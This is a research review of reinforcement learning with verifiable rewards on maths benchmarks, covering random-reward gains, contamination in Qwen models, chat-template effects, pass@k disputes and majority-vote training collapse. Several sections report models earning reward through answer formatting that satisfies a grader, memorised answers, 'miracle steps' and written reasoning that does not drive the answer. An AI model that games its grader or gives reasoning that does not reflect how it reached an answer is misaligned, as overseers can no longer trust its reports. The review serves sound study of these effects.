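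A high completion rate suggests that a model has seen the questions, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it hasn't. The base version of Qwen3-8B completed 32.0% of MATH-500 questions, while the version with further training completed only 5.8%. The further training can't have changed what the model saw in pretraining, so it must have made the model less likely to continue a question word for word.

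The test also measures memory of questions, not of answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given only the first 60% of each question, compared with 72.2% with the full question. It may have recalled the answers, or recalled the rest of the question and then worked out the answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 2.4% correctly from partial questions, but this comparison is uninformative because it answered only 1.6% of the full questions correctly in the same set-up.

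### How much of the gain is adaptation to a template

A chat template surrounds a prompt with markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that hadn't been trained on dialogues in this format. It scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official template and 72.2% without it. The instruction-tuned version, which had been trained with the template, scored 82.2% with it and 83.6% without it.

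Removing the template raised the base model's score by 21.6 points, almost exactly the gain that Shao and colleagues reported from random rewards. When the researchers repeated the random-reward training, accuracy rose only to about the level that the base model reaches without the template. They conclude that much of the apparent gain comes from the model adapting to the template. This conclusion agrees with Shao and colleagues' own prompt experiments.

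*Reasoning or Memorization?* also presents this pattern as a sign of memory recall, but that doesn't follow, because the template lowers scores on newer questions too. Averaged over 16 attempts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 5.8% to 9.5% on LiveMathBench and from 3.5% to 6.9% on AIME 2025 when the template was removed. These increases are smaller in percentage points than the increase on MATH-500, from 48.8% to 68.5%, but proportionally larger.

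The template also suppresses recall. When given 60% of each MATH-500 question, the model answered 20.2% correctly with the template and 53.6% without it. A policy that adapts to the template could therefore recover both memorised material and ordinary problem-solving ability.

### Arithmetic problems that no model had seen

To remove memorisation, the same researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes of them. One five-step problem was:

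45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

The answer is about 8,586.0004. Models almost never match every decimal place, so a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would rarely reward anything. The researchers instead gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

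An answer of 8,586 gets a reward of almost 1. An answer of 8,500 gets 0.495, because it loses the first half of the reward for being off by more than 1 but keeps nearly all of the second half for being only 1% from the correct value.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. Only rewarding correct answers gave steady gains. The model trained this way had a higher average score than the untrained model did when only the best of its 16 attempts at each problem counted. Random rewards and rewards for the model's common wrong answers gave at most small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. An inverted reward, which rewards every wrong answer, quickly ruined performance.

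The researchers reasoned that if Qwen's mathematical strength explained the gains from spurious rewards, those rewards should also work on new problems. The rewards didn't work there, so the researchers attribute the gains on MATH-500 to contamination.

However, the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They require long, exact calculations, whereas MATH-500 problems mostly require the model to find a method and usually have short answers. A habit that helps with one kind of problem may not help with the other. The correct reward also had an advantage besides being correct, because it gave partial credit while the random reward was all or nothing. The experiment shows that spurious rewards don't improve Qwen on every kind of mathematics. To isolate the effect of memorisation, researchers would need new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500.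 AIME 2025 comes closer, and Shao and colleagues' spurious rewards produced little improvement on it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Training with random rewards also changed the model's responses less on MATH-500 than on the ten-step arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text overlap between responses before and after training was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on the arithmetic. Memorised solutions would produce this difference, but so would any well-practised method that the model uses in much the same way each time.

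### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that retrieves memorised answers. They compared the original model with a version that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards. The model has 28 layers, each with an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and is thought to store much of what the model has learned. Yan, Li and colleagues concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall and that later layers adapt to the resulting signal.

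They began by sorting questions into two groups. A question was "leaked" if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and "stable" if it got it right both times. They then used several methods to compare the models and the groups:

- They copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, a layer at a time, and measured how much of the trained model's accuracy this restored. Copying the feed-forward parts restored more than copying the attention parts. The effect stayed high from the early layers to layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.
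- They followed the model's internal state from layer to layer. The difference between how it changed for leaked questions and for stable ones was largest at layers 18 to 20.
- They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell the two groups apart. It worked best at layer 20.

The copying experiment alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, because earlier layers restored accuracy about as well. The case for these layers depends on combining the methods.

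Yan and colleagues tested the layers' role by putting the untrained model's feed-forward weights back into parts of the trained model. The table gives accuracy on the leaked questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Untrained | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added on MATH-500, and 16 of the 38 points on Minerva Math. Accuracy on the stable questions hardly changed. This is good evidence that these layers contribute to the gain, but not that the gain comes from recall, because the definition of "leaked" included every question the model learned to answer, whether it recalled the answer or worked it out.

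The untrained model's score of 78% is also odd for questions that it supposedly got wrong. It suggests that the model could already answer most of them under slightly different conditions. Yan and colleagues also treat Minerva Math as contaminated, which conflicts with the completion test, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only 0.4% of the benchmark's questions. They chose it because scores on it rose sharply after training with spurious rewards, but this assumes part of what they set out to show.

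They then changed the activity of individual neurons while the model was answering. In each layer they picked ten neurons that were strongly active and tended to promote the tokens of the correct answer. At layer 18, amplifying these neurons raised accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 4.4 points and weakening them lowered it by 3.8. Accuracy on LiveMathBench showed no consistent pattern. The increase is weak evidence of memorisation because the researchers used the correct answers to choose the neurons, so amplifying them partly gives the model a hint.

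A more selective version used a classifier to flag questions that the model seemed to be answering from memory, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only for those questions. Training had turned 128 MATH-500 answers from wrong to right. The classifier flagged 79 of those questions, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. By this test, about 15% of the newly correct answers depended on those neurons, though others may depend on memory stored elsewhere. The classifier flagged no questions on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, so the model ran unchanged and its scores stayed the same. Those scores therefore don't show whether weakening the neurons would harm reasoning.

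LiveMathBench scores rose slightly after training, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that these gains came from better answer formatting or from existing ability that training brought out, rather than from recall.

### A Llama model that also improved

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination doesn't explain the gains, partly because they also found a gain outside the Qwen family. Their distilled model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, gained 11 points on MATH-500 from random rewards before its training without clipping collapsed. It also improved when trained with clipping.

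This result can't rule out recall, because Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1, the distilled model's teacher, show contamination on MATH-500. The completion test showed little sign of contamination in the original Llama, but the distilled model could have learned solutions from its teacher.

Their other argument is that the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, didn't achieve similar gains. If it is contaminated, contamination alone isn't enough to produce such gains, but it could still be necessary. The better way to find out is to train and test models on questions whose answers they can't have seen.

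### Random rewards on newly generated problems

Mao and colleagues did this with checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which are copies of the model saved at different points in its training. They used a program to generate 1,000 short word problems from templates and kept 200 for testing. A typical problem is to calculate the change, given the price of several items and the amount paid. The model can't have memorised the answers, but earlier learning could still explain the gains, because the later stage of its training, called mid-training, included problems of this type from the GSM8K training questions.

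The experiment with shared responses compared two learners, the last checkpoint from pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Each generated responses to 500 training problems, and the researchers trained both learners on each set of responses with the same coin-flip rewards. The table summarises 16 runs for each combination of learner and response set.

| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
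|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Both learners had the same luck with rewards, so the starting model must matter too. Clipping can't explain the difference between them, because these runs didn't use it.

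The rise from 13.5% to 80.0% comes from one run. Of the 16 runs in that row, six improved, nine got worse and one finished with the same accuracy. The median final accuracy was 11.5%, below the starting score. Without the best run, the average gain falls from 4.5 points to 0.4. The later checkpoint did better on its own responses, with 13 of 16 runs improving and a median of 19%.

The statistical evidence is also stronger for larger changes in score than for larger improvements. Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons between the learners, and only one was significant after correction for multiple tests. It showed that, with the earlier checkpoint's responses, the later checkpoint's score moved further, whether up or down.

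Scoring complicates the comparison further. Some models answered a question and then wrote another one, and the scoring program could take a number from the second. Mao and colleagues rescored the answers, ignoring everything after a new question began. Under this scoring, the earlier checkpoint's starting accuracy was 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and the later one's was 14.5%. After training, the later checkpoint rose to an average of 38% to 39% under the same scoring, and the earlier one fell to between 21% and 29%.

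The earlier checkpoint was therefore much better at these problems than its original score suggested. The later checkpoint still gained about 24 points on average, which makes its improvement look more reliable. But some of that gain may come from presenting answers so that the program can read them. Mao and colleagues caution that neither scoring rule separates mathematical ability from presentation.

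### Three stages of response to training

In a larger experiment, Mao and colleagues trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints with correct and random rewards. Each checkpoint generated new responses throughout training, as in ordinary GRPO. The researchers described three stages, and the table shows one checkpoint from each.

| Stage | Training so far | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
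|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Receptive | 3,896 billion tokens (end of pretraining) | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Autodidactic | 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

A dormant model doesn't improve with either correct or random rewards. A receptive model improves with correct rewards, and an autodidactic (self-taught) model can also improve with random ones.

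Gains in the third stage are much less stable than its name suggests. The average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points across the 12 mid-training checkpoints and exceeded 10 points at only three. The average over all 12 was 3.7 points. Mid-training made large gains possible, but they were not typical. Of 96 mid-training runs with random rewards, 15 ended with an accuracy of at least 50%, whereas none of the 200 runs from pretraining checkpoints did.

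Other models reached the stages at different times. When the OLMo-3-7B checkpoint from the end of mid-training was trained with random rewards, its score rose from 30.0% to an average of 47.7%, and four of eight runs gained more than 10 points. No tested checkpoint of the smaller SmolLM2-1.7B gained more than 10 points in any run.

Mao and colleagues use these results to define *reachability* as the highest average score that training can achieve from a given starting model, with a fixed budget and fixed rules about the training method and the information it may use. A model's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its reachability. Two pretraining checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the new problems, but after training with correct rewards, one averaged 5.3% and the other 31.1%. The size of this difference is uncertain because each checkpoint had only four runs.

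### Training on meaningless prompts

Random rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, but the model may still learn something from the questions. Mao and colleagues tested this by replacing the questions with other text while keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In one version they also removed the instruction, so the whole prompt was random tokens. They trained the last OLMo-2 mid-training checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before this training, and always tested it on real problems with the instruction.

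| Training prompts | Runs | Average final accuracy | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real problems, with instruction | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% |
| Problems with their words shuffled, with instruction | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% |
| Questions from unrelated subjects, with instruction | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% |
| Random tokens, with instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% |

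One run reached 68.5% without seeing a real problem during this training, so the content of the questions isn't necessary for a large gain. Half of the runs with random tokens and the instruction moved by more than 10 points up or down, while none of the runs with random tokens alone did. But the average score with the instruction was lower than the starting score.

Mao and colleagues suggest that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which some random updates then strengthen. A simpler explanation may be that the test problems carry the same instruction, so training with it probably changes how the model responds to them, for better or worse. The two kinds of random prompt also differed in more than the instruction, since only the version without it excluded digits and words such as "solve".

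The instruction had mixed effects on other models. With random tokens and the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 44.3% to an average of 50.8%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 25.5% to 16.6%. Mao and colleagues also cite *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), in which Clay and colleagues found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were mathematical, but hardly improved its MATH score when the prompts came from general conversations.

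### What choosing the best run contributes

Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards give the model no information about which answers are correct. Choosing the best run afterwards does use such information, because someone has to mark each trained model's answers. They show that choosing one of N runs adds at most log₂ N bits of information, or 4 bits for 16 runs, and point out that a single bit is enough to choose a perfect model over a poor one.

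The best model's accuracy of 80% on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the choice of test questions can't explain why the program accepted far more of its answers. This run shows that 500 small updates in a lucky direction can be enough to make a weak model much stronger, which is evidence about what the model had learned before. But a developer without the correct answers couldn't have told this run from the nine that got worse.

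Reporting each run's best score instead of its final score would inflate the results further. In the larger experiment, 35 of the 96 mid-training runs with random rewards reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 still scored at least 50% at the end. One run on unrelated questions reached 86.0% at step 300 and finished at 22.5%. Reachability is defined by the average over runs, and the average gain in the setting that produced the 80.0% score is 4.5 points.

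### Random rewards as a test for contamination

A developer could test for contamination by training a model with random rewards and checking whether its benchmark score rises, but the evidence suggests that this test would often flag models that hadn't memorised the benchmark and miss models that had. The test relies on the fact that random rewards can't teach a model new answers, so a higher score could mean that the model had already memorised them.

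Treating a score gain as a sign of memorised test questions would raise false alarms. Half of the OLMo-3 runs that started from the end of mid-training gained more than 10 points on problems that a program had just generated. A better response to the template or a more readable answer could also raise the score on a clean benchmark.

It would also miss contaminated models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered 31.8% of MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of their text, compared with 4% on LiveMathBench, so it probably remembers many MATH-500 questions. Yet spurious rewards barely changed its score, probably because its earlier training had left little for them to bring out.

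The check would be more useful if a developer measured the gain from random rewards on both the suspect benchmark and new questions of the same kind and difficulty, using the same prompt and many seeds. A gain only on the old questions would suggest memorisation, while similar gains on both would suggest formatting or general skills. The completion test takes less compute because it needs no training, and a model that can finish the questions word for word has almost certainly seen them.

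## Do correct rewards add ability or bring out existing ability?

On newly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B steady gains, so correct rewards must contribute something that random ones don't. Researchers disagree about what that is, partly because "better reasoning" can mean three things. Training may increase how often the model produces solutions it could already find. It may let the model find solutions it couldn't find before. Or it may make the reasoning valid, and not only the final answer correct.

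A higher pass@1 on questions the model could already solve supports only the first claim. Solving questions it had failed in a very large number of attempts supports the second claim, as long as the answers are too hard to guess. Someone has to check the steps in the model's solutions to establish the third claim.

Some gains support none of the three. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics for 100 steps. The gain was 13.9 points when measured by a program that read only the number after a required marker, but 0.0 points (95% interval −1.2 to +1.3) when Math-Verify searched the full text of the same responses. The model had learned where to put its answer. OLMo-2-7B gained 19.8 points by the first measure and 3.8 by the second, so it did improve, but by much less than the gain measured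 by the first program.

### Untrained models catch up with enough attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) began the dispute over whether RLVR teaches models new solutions with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts before RLVR than after.

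The table follows one run, in which they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

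On new problems, pass@1 almost tripled while pass@256 fell by 5.2 points. Most of the fall came after step 150, when pass@1 was still rising on the training problems but had nearly leveled off on new ones. The run used 128 problems per step and went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so the late drop in pass@256 may come from overfitting to a small training set rather than from a limit of RLVR. Yue and colleagues also overstate the pattern by writing that untrained models consistently score higher at large k. On MATH-500, all six training algorithms they compared gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the untrained model's 96.2%.

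Their better evidence is the overlap between the questions each model solved. On AIME 2024, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 questions at least once, and the untrained model solved all 19 and four more. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the untrained model solved 19 of those.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's responses were likely under the untrained model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the tokens of a text higher probabilities. The trained model's responses scored about as low as the untrained model's more typical ones, and they conclude that the reasoning was already in the untrained model. But they used only two questions, and because perplexity averages over tokens, the test could easily miss one decisive step that the untrained model almost never takes. In a 500-token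 response, a single token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes the response 10,000 times rarer but raises its perplexity by less than 2%.

### Lucky guesses at large k

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would get 64% of the questions right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that could narrow each answer down to 100 equally plausible numbers would get 72% right at least once in 128 attempts. Training makes a model repeat the same answers more often across attempts, so it gets fewer lucky correct answers even if its reasoning is no worse. Part of the untrained models' lead when k, the number of attempts, is large could therefore come from guessing.

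Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing. They removed the AIME questions that the untrained model occasionally got right without any reasoning, which left 18 of 30, and saw much the same pattern. They also read solutions to six of the hardest remaining questions, and found at least one sound solution to five from the untrained model and to four from the trained model. The programming results support the same conclusion, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

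People reading solutions by hand can also miss errors. Yue and colleagues print several solutions as examples of the untrained model's correct reasoning, and one of them contains two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and the answer, 73, is right.

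Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a response only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another team had trained from it with RLVR. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each solution several times. By ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. It had little or no advantage on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model needed only a few attempts to produce a correctly reasoned solution, and none on Minerva Math, which has many physics problems.

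This is good evidence that guesses account for some of the catching up. It is less certain how much, because the judge may have accepted too many of the trained model's flawed solutions. Zhou and colleagues found that judges miss far more of a strong model's mistakes than of a weak one's. Wen and colleagues did check some difficult cases by hand, and the trained model still scored well when a solution counted only if the judge accepted it on every reading. A lead that lasts to 1,024 attempts shows that the untrained model rarely finds a solution, not that it can't find one.

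Longer training might widen the range of questions a model can solve, but here too the results conflict. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues trained for longer than usual in *ProRL* (2025) and found new reasoning patterns but also a loss in pass@k. Liu and colleagues suspected that earlier runs had covered a single subject and stopped too soon. The paper on the AceReason-Nemotron model (2025) reported higher pass@k for k up to 1,024, most clearly on recent programming problems.

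### Testing skills left out of training

A more direct test is to leave a skill out of training and see whether the model still acquires it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) did this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 8, 2 and 3 and a target of 7, the player can write 8/2 + 3. The researchers removed the pattern A/B + C, and every four-number pattern built on it, from the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

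The model still learned the missing patterns, first with three numbers and then with four. Before training, it could write expressions of this form but very rarely wrote them for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. Training taught it when a pattern applies. This result comes about as close as any in these experiments to showing a new ability, although the patterns weren't new to the model.

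*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems into longer ones. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on two-part problems scored 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% when trained on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are averages over single attempts, so the models might have been able to solve many of the same problems before this training, given enough tries.

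Practising skills separately may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used tasks on data structures, the ways programs store and look up information. Training on single skills often improved those skills but didn't reliably help with tasks that combined them. In the two more successful experiments, the models had already practised combining skills, and the tests gave them new combinations or longer chains.

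All of these tasks use concepts that appear in a language model's pretraining data, such as division or lists. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) accordingly concludes from earlier experiments that models may learn to combine skills they already have, but it remains unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

### Training with no outside check

If RLVR only made existing solutions more frequent, a model might be able to train without known correct answers, using its own most common answer to each problem as the reference. Rewards based on this majority answer can be surprisingly accurate early in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly get no reward.

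He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let p be the probability of the model's most common answer and β the strength of the KL penalty. If the majority answer earns 1 and every other answer 0, the policy that best balances reward and penalty gives the majority answer this probability:

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

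With β = 1, a probability of 40% becomes 64%. Repeating the calculation from each new policy gives 83% and then 93%. A real update moves the probability only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% as long as the most common answer stays the same and each update makes that answer more likely. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so, as with falling entropy, the model gets better at some questions and worse at others.

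They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority-vote rewards worked as well as correct ones. Later the model's answers to the same problem agreed more and more while its accuracy fell. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty or the number of rollouts mostly changed when this happened. With the most stable settings they found, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps. Rewards based on the model's confidence failed too, some because the model wrote shorter and shorter answers and others because it repeated itself.

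A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average score falling. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which pass@1 held steady or rose, while the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%.

With training sets of 32 or 128 problems, accuracy stayed stable for all 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more led to collapse. In one run, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, and scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still improved. Those gains can't have come from learning correct answers, so this is further evidence that training can bring out ability the model already has.

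One result from He et al. seems to go beyond that. After training on majority votes, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.1% with single attempts, while a majority vote over 1,024 attempts by the untrained model scored 50.8%. If training only made the model give its most common answer to each question more often, it couldn't beat the vote, so learning on some questions must have helped on others. The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because He et al. give AIME 2024 as the test, and Gupta and Joshi report 40.2% on that test for the same model after this kind of training.

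An outside check prevents much of the damage. Another study that Gupta and Joshi cite counted a majority answer only if it passed the proof checker Lean. For one model, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 with correct reference answers. Correct rewards therefore matter most on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, because sharpening alone makes the model worse on them.

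### Right answers from faulty steps

If a response counts as correct only when its reasoning is sound, better answer matching can't remove the false positives where flawed reasoning reaches the right answer. Wen and colleagues prove that, with large groups, training should still favour sound reasoning if it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The difference between those two rates is J with soundness as the standard, so this proof has the same weakness as the theory of random errors, which is that it averages over all unsound responses. An unsound habit that nearly always leads to the right answer, such as recalling a memorised one, still gets a positive advantage. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce such habits. When they repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps the model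 answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, classified the faults in solutions that reached the right answer. The solutions came from a Qwen3-4B model that they had trained on final answers alone. Some generalised from a few cases, some divided by a quantity without checking that it wasn't zero, and some contained a *miracle step*, a jump to the correct result with no valid derivation. On one problem, the model tried two pairs of functions that failed, then wrote down the correct pair and checked it for a single number.

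Mang and colleagues suspected that the model was recalling answers from memory, so they made it answer without any reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. This is consistent with recall, but informed guesses could also put the correct answer among 64 candidates, and Mang and colleagues describe the link between recall and miracle steps as a correlation.

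Next they replaced the answer check with a model that scored each solution against criteria for that problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. The table shows pass@1024 on AIME 2024.

| Reward in training | Right final answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Score for the whole solution | 83.9% | 62.6% |

In the first row, more than half of the questions that pass@1024 counts as solved had no sound solution in 1,024 attempts. The improvement in the second row is harder to interpret because the policy may have benefited from the mathematical knowledge of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger Google model, as well as from the attention to steps. Gemini wrote the criteria and supplied the scores that trained the scoring model. Gemini also judged the final results, though a comparison with human judgements found no bias towards either policy.

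Two larger models from 2025 also reached right answers through faulty reasoning. The researchers tested them on 32 questions for which every right answer from their small model was unsound. They found faulty reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates are probably higher than usual because of how the questions were chosen.

The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and measured how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the answer is as likely near the beginning as at the end, the reasoning wasn't needed. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks, the importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended close to zero on 18. On 17 tasks,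 it also became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

Training the model to answer directly, without reasoning, worked about as well as training it with reasoning on the tasks that ended with low values on both measures. The model had improved at these tasks, but not through the steps it wrote down. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On other tasks, Yu and colleagues raised both measures by rewarding them directly, with no loss of accuracy. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) likewise found that small models produced the most valid reasoning when 90% of the reward depended on the steps and 10% on the answer.

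### When a rare solution counts as a new one

One reason to think that correct rewards bring out existing ability is that RLVR can reinforce only responses the policy has sampled, so the policy could already produce each solution when it was rewarded. Another is that a model can improve a lot when trained on too few problems to teach it much mathematics. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on eight problems, and its MATH-500 score rose by 29.7 points before the training reward levelled off. At the same step, a run with 2,048 problems was no better on average.

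A model's starting point also predicts how much it gains from training. He and colleagues found that, of seven models, the ones that lasted longest on majority-vote rewards also improved most with correct ones. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the earliest OLMo-2 checkpoints gained almost nothing even from correct rewards. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of trained models and concluded that RLVR changes the probabilities of their outputs but not their internal representation of arithmetic errors. On this reading, Qwen's switch to code reasoning under random rewards is an extreme case of what RLVR normally does.

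Defenders of the teaching view can reply that the point about sampling holds for each update but not for a whole run. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time. The chance of a complete solution is 1 in 10 billion, so no realistic number of attempts would produce one, even though the policy can sometimes take each step correctly. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the chance becomes 35%. The Countdown model learned in this order, with three-number patterns before four-number ones. MATH-500 is therefore a poor place to look for new abilities, because Qwen2.5-7B could already solve 96.2% of it within 256 attempts.

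The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether new combinations of old steps count as a new ability. The Countdown experiment is good evidence that correct rewards can teach such combinations, but none of these experiments shows that they can teach new steps. For ordinary benchmark gains in short training runs, the pass@k results favour the view that rewards bring out existing ability, whichever definition is used.

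Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and He and colleagues' main experiments used one with 1.7 billion. Frontier systems are far more capable, and in 2026 they proved theorems that had been open for many years. They can't have memorised proofs that nobody had written, and where a proof checker has accepted every step, lucky guesses and miracle steps are ruled out too. But these systems combine extensive pretraining, reinforcement learning and a great deal of computation on each problem, and a finished proof doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, a developer would have to test the same model from before RLVR, with the same tools and number of attempts.
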